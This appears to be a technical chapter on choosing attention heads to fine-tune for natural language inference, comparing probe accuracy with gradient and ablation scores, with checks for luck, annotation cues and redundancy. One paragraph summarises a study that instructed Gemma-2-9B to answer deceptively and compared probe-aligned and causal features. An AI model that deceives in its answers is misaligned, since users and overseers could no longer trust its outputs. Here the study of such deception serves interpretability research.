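A head can also encode the label nonlinearly. Suppose one number in its output is $a=1$ if the ferry has passengers in the premise and $a=-1$ if the ferry is empty, and a second number, $b$, encodes the same information for the hypothesis. The label is then the product $ab$, because it is 1 when the sentences agree and $-1$ when they conflict. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression sets both weights to zero and does no better than guessing, even though a later MLP can compute the product.

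Finally, a head may produce nearly the same output for every pair and push every answer towards *no*. A constant output carries no information about the label, so the probe's accuracy is at chance. Removing the head would still change many answers, and fine-tuning the head could help a lot if the model outputs *no* too often.

### What determines the gain from tuning

The gain from a small amount of training depends on the gradient of the loss. Take the lightest form of tuning, an offset $v$ on one head, and for simplicity add it only at the last token. Let $\ell_i(z_i)$ be the loss on pair $i$ as a function of the head's output. For a small offset,

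$$\ell_i(z_i+v)\approx \ell_i(z_i)+g_i\cdot v,\qquad g_i=\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_i}$$

Averaging over the training pairs gives a change in loss of about $g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the average of the $g_i$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ starts from $v=0$ and moves to $v=-\eta g$, so the first step changes the loss by

$$\Delta L\approx g\cdot(-\eta g)=-\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

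The gain from the first step is therefore proportional to the squared length of $g$. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads*, prove the corresponding result for training the heads' own weights in infinitely small steps. The loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the selected heads' squared gradient norms, so choosing the $K$ heads with the largest gradients reduces it fastest at the start. They also show that the starting gradients remain informative for a while if the gradient norm doesn't change too quickly during training. However, the result is about training loss, while the tuning gain is an improvement on new examples.

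Probe accuracy depends on something else. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between a head's average outputs for the two labels, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of its outputs within each label, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ separates them best. With equal numbers of each label, a probe along this direction has accuracy

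$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Everything in this formula comes from the head's outputs and the labels, while $g$ depends on what the rest of the model does with those outputs.

Two invented heads with two-number outputs show how far apart the scores can be. Head A outputs $(1,0)$ for entailment and $(-1,0)$ for contradiction, but no later layer uses it. Head B outputs $(0.5,\,0.2)$ for every pair, and later layers turn this into a bias towards *no*. With a learning rate of 0.01:

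| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Average gradient $g$ | $(0,0)$ | $(3,-4)$ |
| Squared length of $g$ | 0 | 25 |
| First offset $v$ | $(0,0)$ | $(-0.03,\,0.04)$ |
| Approximate change in loss | 0 | $-0.25$ |

Probe ranking would choose head A, and an offset there would achieve nothing.

Causal importance isn't the same as $g$ either. Let $m_i$ be the model's score for *yes* minus its score for *no*, $p_i$ the probability it gives the correct answer, and $J$ the gradient of $m_i$ with respect to the head's output, which measures how strongly the head affects the answer. If $J$ is about the same for every pair,

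$$g\approx -J\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The sum is zero when the model's errors on entailment and contradiction balance. A head with a large $J$ can then strongly influence every answer even though a small offset brings no improvement, because any shift that helped one class would hurt the other equally.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by alignment with the weights of a true/false probe, and then by the average size of the gradient of the model's true/false margin, a measure closer to $J$ than to $g$. The rank correlation was only 0.10, and 12 features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings.

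Twelve is still far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. So the probe's ranking gave some information about what the model used. But these were features of a single probe, and ranking heads by the accuracy of separate probes might work better or worse.

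### Redundant heads

The top $K$ heads could be a poor set to tune even if each were worth tuning by itself, because they may carry the same information. Suppose ten heads each write the same copy of the label into the residual stream, and a later layer answers *entailment* whenever the sum of these copies is positive. All ten heads have perfect probe accuracy and rank in the top ten. Removing one changes no answers, because nine tenths of the signal remains, but removing all ten would leave the model unable to do the task.

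Tuning all ten heads is equally wasteful if an offset on any of them has the same effect, because the loss then depends only on the total $v_1+\dots+v_{10}$. One gradient step on all ten moves this total by $-10\,\eta g$, as would one step on a single head with ten times the learning rate. An eleventh head that reached 70% by recognising a kind of contradiction the others missed would be more useful, but it would rank below all of them.

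GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has redundant heads of this sort. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it uses three main heads to supply *Mary*. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

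A better score for single heads wouldn't fully solve this problem. Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup head can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure computed for one head at a time in the intact model, whether it uses activations, gradients or the effect of removing that head. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four heads together cut accuracy by 69 percentage points, from 84.3% to 15.1%, while the drops from removing each head separately added up to only 37 points.

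A head's effect also depends on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained a gate on every head in four Llama 3 models to find which heads helped or hurt on a task, and repeated this ten times for each model and task. They found that 84% of heads helped or hurt in at least one run. On syntax and common-sense questions, fewer than 5% helped in every run for most of the models, while 18% to 38% did on mathematics. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each enough to do the task. If so, a probe-ranked set could work well without being the best one, and so could a random set.

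*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced the attention weights of individual heads with fixed patterns. A small loss from replacing one head did not reliably predict the result of replacing many heads and then training the model further.

### The case for probe ranking

Information that a model doesn't use can mislead someone trying to explain the model, but it may be useful for improving it. In the adding network of Geiger and colleagues, which computes $i+j+k$, the unit containing $k$ has no effect on the output, so an ablation would rank it last even though a probe would find it. If the task changes to computing $i+j$, changing that unit's output weight from 0 to $-1$ is enough, because $(i+j+k)-k=i+j$.

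Language models also encode correct answers that they don't give. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final-layer stream using only trials where the model chose the wrong candidate. The probe identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. If the same is true of entailment, a head that encodes the correct label for pairs the model gets wrong is a promising one to fine-tune.

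This argument is strongest when the head's output slice $W_O^{(l,h)}$ is trainable. Let $u$ now be the direction in the stream that most increases the *yes*-minus-*no* score. If $u$ and the probability $p$ of the correct answer are about the same for every pair, and the two labels are equally common, the gradient for the output slice at the last token is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_O^{(l,h)}}\approx-\frac{1-p}{2}\,\Delta\mu^{\top}u$$

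Here $\Delta\mu$ and $u$ are row vectors, so the product is a matrix of the same shape as the slice. All the heads in a layer add to the stream at the same point, so they share the same $u$. Within a layer, the heads whose average outputs differ most between the labels have the largest gradients. Probe accuracy also rises with this difference, but it depends on the difference relative to the spread, so a head with tiny but very consistent outputs can have a perfect probe and a small gradient. $u$ differs between layers, and the probes contain no information about it.

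The gradient also points along $\Delta\mu$, the direction that worked better than the probe's weights in Inference-Time Intervention. Sadeghi and Becker steered the residual streams of three models at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means, but the two were about equally effective for sentiment.

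Sometimes no fixed direction works well for steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found no correlation ($r=-0.002$) between a probe's confidence on an example and the effect of steering on it. About 88% of the signal used for steering was shared with computations the model needed for the task.

How well probe accuracy predicts where to intervene also varies by model and label. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech-recognition models. For speaker sex or gender in Whisper, the rank correlation was 0.004, and the best layer for probing was 14 layers before the best one for steering. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the two best layers were adjacent.

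The other argument for probes is that they take less compute. Luo and colleagues point out that testing heads by altering them one at a time requires a separate evaluation for each head on each example. For 1,024 heads and 5,000 sentence pairs, that is more than five million model runs. Probes need 5,000 runs and 1,024 small regressions, and the experimenter can reuse the stored outputs with a different set of labels.

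Probing saves much less compute when the alternative is gradient scoring. Scoring every head by gradient takes one backward pass per example, which uses roughly one to two times as much compute as the forward pass and needs more memory. For a few thousand sentence pairs, most experimenters with the resources to fine-tune the heads can also compute their gradients.

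## Checking whether the probe scores mean anything

Several checks on a head's probe accuracy need only the stored head outputs or another run of the frozen model. They can expose heads whose scores come from luck or from giveaway words in the sentences, but they can't show whether the model uses the information a probe detects.

### How well useless heads can score

Suppose that no head carries any information about the label, so each probe in effect flips a coin on 500 validation pairs, half of them entailed and half contradicted. The standard error of each head's accuracy is

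$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. A single useless head would usually score between 46% and 54%. But the procedure scores 1,024 heads and keeps the best, and the largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best useless head would therefore score about

$$50\%+3.25\times2.24\%\approx57\%$$

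If every head were useless, the top 48 would average 54.7%, and the lowest of those would score 53.7%. With 5,000 validation pairs, the best head would reach only about 52%.

The best head in Inference-Time Intervention had a probe accuracy of 83.3%, which is too high to be explained by luck. Luck matters more for lower-ranked heads near the cutoff for selection.

The 57% figure is correct only if the heads' scores are independent, and they aren't. Many heads copy the same content from the residual stream, and they are all tested on the same pairs, so their probes tend to be right by chance on the same ones. If any two scores have correlation $\rho$, the best head's expected lead over the average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho=0.5$, the best useless head would score about 55%. The correlation also means that all the scores can rise or fall together by a point or two.

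An experimenter won't know $\rho$ in advance but can find the right threshold without it. They shuffle the labels among the pairs, refit every probe, and record the best score, repeating this 200 times. The threshold is the score that the best head beat in only ten of the shuffles. If every head were useless, at least one would still pass it 5% of the time. The procedure takes about 205,000 small regressions and no further runs of the model.

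Shuffling the labels also reveals mistakes, such as validation pairs that leaked into the training set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran this control on models trained on synthetic sequence tasks. On one task, parity, the probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy with shuffled labels and at least 99.97% with the real ones.

### Whether the ranking is stable

A simple way to test the ranking is to split the validation pairs in half, rank the heads on each half, and correlate the two rankings. Suppose that the heads' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. On 250 pairs the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the correlation between the halves should be roughly

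$$r=\frac{5^2}{5^2+3.2^2}\approx0.71$$

The full set of 500 pairs gives a more reliable ranking than either half. The Spearman-Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, estimates its reliability at 0.83.

The ranking can be unstable near the cut-off even when the correlation across all 1,024 heads is high, because the correlation may only reflect a clear gap between useful and useless heads. Counting the heads that appear in the top 48 of both halves would test this more directly. Two random sets of 48 would share about two heads. All the hypotheses for one SNLI caption should again go in the same half. Refitting the probes on separate halves of the training data would also capture the noise from training.

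For two particular heads, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their standard errors. In the made-up ranking used earlier to explain the procedure, the last selected head scored 72% and the first rejected head 71%. Both probes labelled the same 500 pairs, so only the pairs on which one was right and the other wrong can separate them. Say that there are 30 such pairs in favour of the first head and 25 in favour of the second. McNemar's test gives

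$$z=\frac{30-25}{\sqrt{30+25}}\approx0.67$$

Two equally good heads would differ by this much about half the time, so these heads are best described as tied. Even if the probes disagreed on only five pairs and the first head was right on all five, the two-sided p-value would be 0.06.

These checks don't catch a consistent error. A head that only detects the word *not* will rank high in both halves and pass every paired test.

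### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can't raise its validation accuracy by memorising individual training pairs, since those pairs don't appear in the validation set. But it can still score well by memorising something found in both sets, such as a word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this. They were probing ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with these tags, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies, which for attention heads would be

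$$\text{selectivity}(l,h)=S(l,h)-S_{\text{control}}(l,h)$$

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes would have seemed equivalent if they had been compared only on the real tags.

Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. These are Hewitt and Liang's results for the linear probe:

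| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from the first layer and use it to predict the tag.

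Sentence pairs need a different control task, one that assigns random labels according to a feature that recurs in both training and validation. If each pair got its own random label, nothing a probe learned in training would carry over to validation, and every head would score near 50%. Subtracting 50 from every head's score would leave the ranking unchanged.

In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) randomly assigned one of the three labels to each distinct noun, then gave every SICK pair the label of its first noun. The thesis probed the residual stream after each layer, at the last token of the prompt, so its scores are for layers rather than heads. It tested Olmo 3 7B, which was trained almost entirely on English, and Tiny Aya, a smaller multilingual model.

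In Olmo's earliest layers, the probes learned the meaningless noun labels better than the entailment labels, giving a selectivity of about −0.2. Selectivity turned positive around layers 10 to 12. At the last layer, the English probe had an F1 score (an accuracy measure averaged over the labels) of 0.90 and a selectivity of 0.26, so the control probe still scored about 0.64. These results give reason to doubt a good entailment score from a head in the first few layers.

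The thesis also shows why ranking heads by selectivity may be a mistake. Tiny Aya's probes were nearly as good at entailment, with an English F1 of 0.88 at the last layer, but their selectivity levelled off at around 0.14 to 0.16 because they scored better on the control task. Ranking by selectivity lowers a head's rank if it also encodes the identity of the first noun, and it isn't obvious why that would make the head worse to fine-tune.

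*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random word tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether a high score on random tags reflects only the probe's own learning.

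Control tasks are probably more useful for choosing the probe than for ranking the heads. Hewitt and Liang raised a linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 by restricting its weight matrix to rank 10, and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on the real task. A two-label entailment probe has less to restrict because it has a single weight vector, but an experimenter can still compare regularisation strengths by selectivity and real-task accuracy.

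### Untrained models and description length

The first row of the table above comes from a network that had learned nothing about context, yet its probe scored within 0.3 points of the probe on ELMo's second layer. Untrained models are a useful baseline because even random weights pass on information about which words are present. To get this baseline for attention heads, an experimenter keeps the word vectors, randomises the weights above them, and runs the same probes. If a trained head scores no better than its untrained counterpart, the probe gives no evidence that the head learned anything about entailment during training.

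Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that accuracy is too blunt for these comparisons, because it ignores how hard the probe had to work. They measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender and receiver first use one bit per label (for two labels). They then both train a probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next block, and repeat. With $C$ labels, head outputs $z$ and blocks ending at $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total is

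$$L=t_1\log_2 C-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Here is an invented comparison of two heads that end up equally easy to read:

| Pairs sent | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| 51–100 | 35 bits | 48 bits |
| 101–200 | 65 bits | 85 bits |
| 201–500 | 180 bits | 180 bits |
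| Total | 330 bits | 363 bits |

Head A has the shorter code because its probe needs fewer examples. That could matter for fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs, where the model has little time to find a faint signal. Code length also depends on how confident the probe is, so it can separate heads even when hundreds of them tie at perfect accuracy.

On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe got 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity was negative. Code length was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while code length was never shorter for them. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two layers also changed with the probe's random seed. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed and trailed by 97.38% to 97.48% with another. The two layers' code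 lengths were clearly different.

These probes were neural networks with up to 1,000 units per hidden layer, which can memorise far more than logistic regression on 128 numbers. Fitting a logistic regression is also a convex problem, so the random seed should hardly affect the result. Using description length is therefore likely to help less for a linear probe on attention heads.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

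With entailment labels, high selectivity is weaker evidence that the activations encode the property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests. A head that detects the word *not* would have high selectivity even if it didn't encode entailment, because it would help a probe find contradictions but not predict random first-noun labels.

Such cues are common because of how people wrote the datasets. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. With three labels, it did far better than always giving the most common one:

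| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found the same problem in six of ten datasets.

Crowdworkers who have to write a contradiction quickly often negate something, so *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are strong signs of the contradiction label. *Sleeping* is another, because it contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Entailed hypotheses use more general words than the premise, such as *animal* for *dog*. Neutral ones add a detail or a purpose, which makes them longer. Their median length in SNLI is nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. The same patterns appear in the ferry examples at the start, where *forty passengers* became *people* in the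 entailed hypothesis and the neutral one added a holiday.

Trained models benefit from these cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly. The best of three entailment models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

Another cue is the overlap in words between the two sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261. They then used templates to build a test set, HANS, in which half of the examples have this overlap but no entailment. For example, *The doctor was paid by the actor* does not entail *The doctor paid the actor*. Four models trained on MultiNLI nearly always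 answered *entailment*. On the examples where that was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, while chance was 50%. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of non-entailed HANS examples. Among the methods that preserved BERT's accuracy on entailed examples, the best raised these scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. This matters twice for head selection, because the same labels are used to choose the heads and then to train them.

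Which cue makes probe scores misleading depends on the dataset and the labels. Ramos Fernandez found that in SICK, premise and hypothesis share on average 61.0% of their words for entailment pairs, 66.3% for contradiction and 35.7% for neutral. Overlap therefore mostly distinguishes neutral pairs from the other two. Dropping the neutral pairs removes most of that cue but leaves negation, which signals contradiction in SICK as well.

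A new dataset can still have cues in the hypothesis that give away the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI and tested them on pairs written by GPT-4. The models were more accurate on those pairs (82% and 88%) than on SNLI (64% and 72%). *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a harder dataset, has weaker cues but still has some. A hypothesis-only model trained on it scored between 41.5% and 51.0% on its three parts.

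### Scoring heads without the giveaways

The simplest correction is to give each head a hypothesis-only score and subtract it. The experimenter pairs every hypothesis with a premise drawn at random from another example, keeps the original label, and runs the frozen model again. The label now depends on the hypothesis alone. A new probe for each head, trained and validated on these mismatched pairs, gives a score $S_{\text{hyp}}$, and the corrected score is

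$$D(l,h)=S(l,h)-S_{\text{hyp}}(l,h)$$

Deleting the premise would also work, but it changes the prompt's format, and the model may process the hypothesis differently as a result.

Take three invented heads with two labels:

| Head | Full pairs | Random premises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| B | 72% | 50% | 22 |
| C | 90% | 70% | 20 |

The correction rightly moves B above A, but it also puts B above C, which labels far more pairs correctly. C loses 20 points for carrying a cue, even though its accuracy may hardly depend on that cue. The difference is also noisier than either score, with a standard error of up to about 3 points on 500 pairs. The difference works better as a filter, for example to drop heads where it is below 10 points, than as the ranking itself.

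Shuffling labels within groups partly avoids the subtraction problem. A similar problem arose in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), whose probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Early positions succeeded more often than late ones, so one control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat this control. For entailment, one could shuffle labels only among pairs to which a hypothesis-only classifier gives about the same probability. A head that encodes only that classifier's cues should then score no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

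Removing the easy examples is less reliable. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing *no* makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Filtering can still reduce a cue. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, guessing among three labels from word overlap alone was right 56.95% of the time before filtering and 39.66% on the hard subset afterwards.

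Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead, and with matched sets an experimenter can do this exactly. Each set combines two premises with two hypotheses:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry left before the tug. | The tug left after the ferry. | entailment |
| The ferry left before the tug. | The ferry left after the tug. | contradiction |
| The tug left before the ferry. | The tug left after the ferry. | contradiction |
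| The tug left before the ferry. | The ferry left after the tug. | entailment |

Every sentence appears once with each label, and all four pairs share exactly the same words, so a probe cannot predict the label from the hypothesis, the premise or the word overlap alone.

A probe could still get three of the four labels right by adding up separate evidence from each sentence, so a set should count as correct only if all four are right. Let the premises contribute $f_1$ and $f_2$ to the probe's score and the hypotheses $g_1$ and $g_2$, with a positive total meaning entailment. The two entailed pairs need $f_1+g_1>0$ and $f_2+g_2>0$, so $f_1+f_2+g_1+g_2$ must be positive. The two contradicted pairs need $f_1+g_2<0$ and $f_2+g_1<0$, which makes the same sum negative, so no additive score can get all four right. A probe that gets whole sets right is therefore reading an output in which the model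 has compared the sentences. Random guessing would get one set in 16 right on average.

The example has its own shortcut, because the entailed hypotheses always reverse the order of the two boats. Adding hypotheses such as *The ferry left earlier than the tug* fixes that. HANS templates can supply more examples, but McCoy and colleagues labelled them only as entailment or non-entailment because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart.

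If a probe trained on SNLI fails on matched sets, it relied on cues, but the head may still encode the relation in another direction. Retraining the probe on some matched sets and testing it on others, with different nouns and relations, shows whether the head does encode it. Template sentences are so narrow that ranking all the heads on them could favour heads that mainly track the words *before* and *after*. A reasonable compromise is to rank heads on natural pairs and require the selected ones to pass the matched test.

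The closest published work on scoring individual heads with inference labels ran into the same problem. Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, gave models a set of premises and a statement to judge as true or false. Their QK-score involves no trained probe. For each head, it takes the query vector at the answer word and the key vector at the end of the statement, and computes their dot product:

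$$S_{QK}^{(l,h)}=q_{\text{answer}}^{(l,h)}\cdot k_{\text{statement}}^{(l,h)}$$

The head's prediction is the answer with the higher score. The researchers chose heads using 600 synthetic examples, half true and half false, and tested them on at least 1,000 others. The best heads predicted validity up to 14% better than the model's own answers.

Tulchinskii and colleagues warn that the method needs at least about 400 calibration questions and that, with carelessly chosen calibration data, it would select heads that "guess the answer from the form of the question". In their transfer tests, a head's high score on one dataset did not always carry over to another. One head in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 71% to 80% on a second dataset but only 24% to 45% on a third. A head in a 7-billion-parameter model scored 45% to 52% on the second dataset and 57% to 77% on the third. Anyone ranking heads on SNLI should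 therefore test the top-scoring heads on MultiNLI before tuning them.

### When a low score misleads

The checks so far test for heads that score too high, but a head can also score too low because the probe is applied in the wrong place.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1's activations partway through its reasoning to predict which of four answers it would eventually give. A linear probe on a single token's activation reached 31.85%, not far above chance. An attention probe, which learns how to weight and combine the activations of all tokens so far, reached 87.98%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24%, so the extra accuracy didn't come from the probe learning the task by itself. The answer was in the activations, but at tokens that varied from one response to the next.

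The gap would probably be smaller for entailment. Boppana and colleagues probed the residual stream at arbitrary points in long texts, while an entailment probe reads the last token of a short prompt, just before the model has to answer. Still, an attention probe could catch heads that do their work at an earlier token, and for one head it needs only one extra vector $a$ of 128 numbers to weight the tokens:

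$$\bar z=\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(a\cdot z_t)\,z_t$$

An ordinary linear probe then takes $\bar z$ as input. Storing head outputs for every token takes far more space than storing them for the last token alone, so this is worth trying on a few hundred pairs first. If the ranking changes a lot, the last token was a poor place to measure, and an offset or weight update that acts at every token could still use the heads that the last-token ranking missed.

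## Does the model use what the probe reads?

The adding network of Geiger and colleagues didn't use information that a probe could read perfectly, but a toy example can't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers have trained models on data where some property is useless for the task and checked whether probes can still detect it. They have also edited a property in a trained model's activations and measured the change in its output. Most of these experiments edit a whole layer's activations, not the output of one head.

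### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained entailment models on subsets of MultiNLI in which one grammatical property never varied. In one subset, both main verbs in every pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model tell entailment from contradiction. Another subset had only singular subjects, and a third had only singular objects. The subsets had between 43,178 and 102,452 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on equal numbers of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

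They then froze the models and trained probes to tell past from present tense, or singular from plural, on separate sentences that included both. The words that gave away the answer differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. Chance was 50%. These are the results for a bidirectional LSTM, an older recurrent network, that averages its outputs over each sentence:

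| Property probed | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four models, holding the property constant never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the LSTM learned its word vectors from scratch, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even models trained from scratch encoded some useless information. In a synthetic task, Ravichander and colleagues labelled a pair of strings as entailed if both began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. Probes detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the label. Smaller networks encoded less information about the *c*.

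A pretrained transformer starts with far more than word vectors, so an accurate probe on one of its heads may reflect something the model learned for another purpose. The comparison is limited, though, because these models were not transformers and the probes were small neural networks. The automatic labels used to build the tense subset agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so some pairs probably weren't in the past tense. Tense is also not the answer to the task, as the entailment label is. An entailment model has to work out that label somewhere, so the label can't be useless to the model as a whole, but the model may not use the copy in a particular head.

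### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They erased a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
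3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations.

For a probe with a single weight vector $w$, step 2 is

$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

This makes $w\cdot h$ zero for every input, so the old probe always gives the same answer. With more than two labels, the probe has a weight vector for each label, and each round removes several directions.

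Removing directions can damage a model even if it doesn't use the property they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the model back the correct labels for the property and fine-tuned its output layer. If performance recovered, the loss was mostly due to the missing property.

BERT's activations have 768 numbers. Before any erasure, it identified 94% of words correctly, with the words visible in its input:

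| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
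| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing would (59%), but erasing that information did not harm the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure (p = 0.87), and concluded that probe accuracy doesn't indicate how important the information is to the model.

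The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The damage also exactly tracks the number of directions removed, so the raw losses partly reflect how much of the vector was removed. Counting only the damage beyond that caused by random removal raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy from −0.09 to 0.58. That is also not significantly different from zero with six properties, but probe accuracy could still be a useful, if unreliable, guide.

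Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at different layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing coarse part of speech harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes could read part of speech accurately only in the last layers, so choosing layers by probe accuracy would have missed layer 3.

INLP turned out to be imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions reduced BERT's accuracy more than INLP did. BERT identified 8.7% of words after INLP erased syntactic relations, and 4.7% after random removal.

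More precise methods gave clearer results. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that removes all linear information about a label. Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs labelled entailment, $y$ the label (1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction) and $\Delta\mu$ the difference between the two classes' average activations. If the experimenter knows each pair's label, the edit is

$$h' = h-(y-\pi)\,\Delta\mu$$

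Both classes now have the same average, so a linear probe can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Another version of the method doesn't need labels when the model runs.

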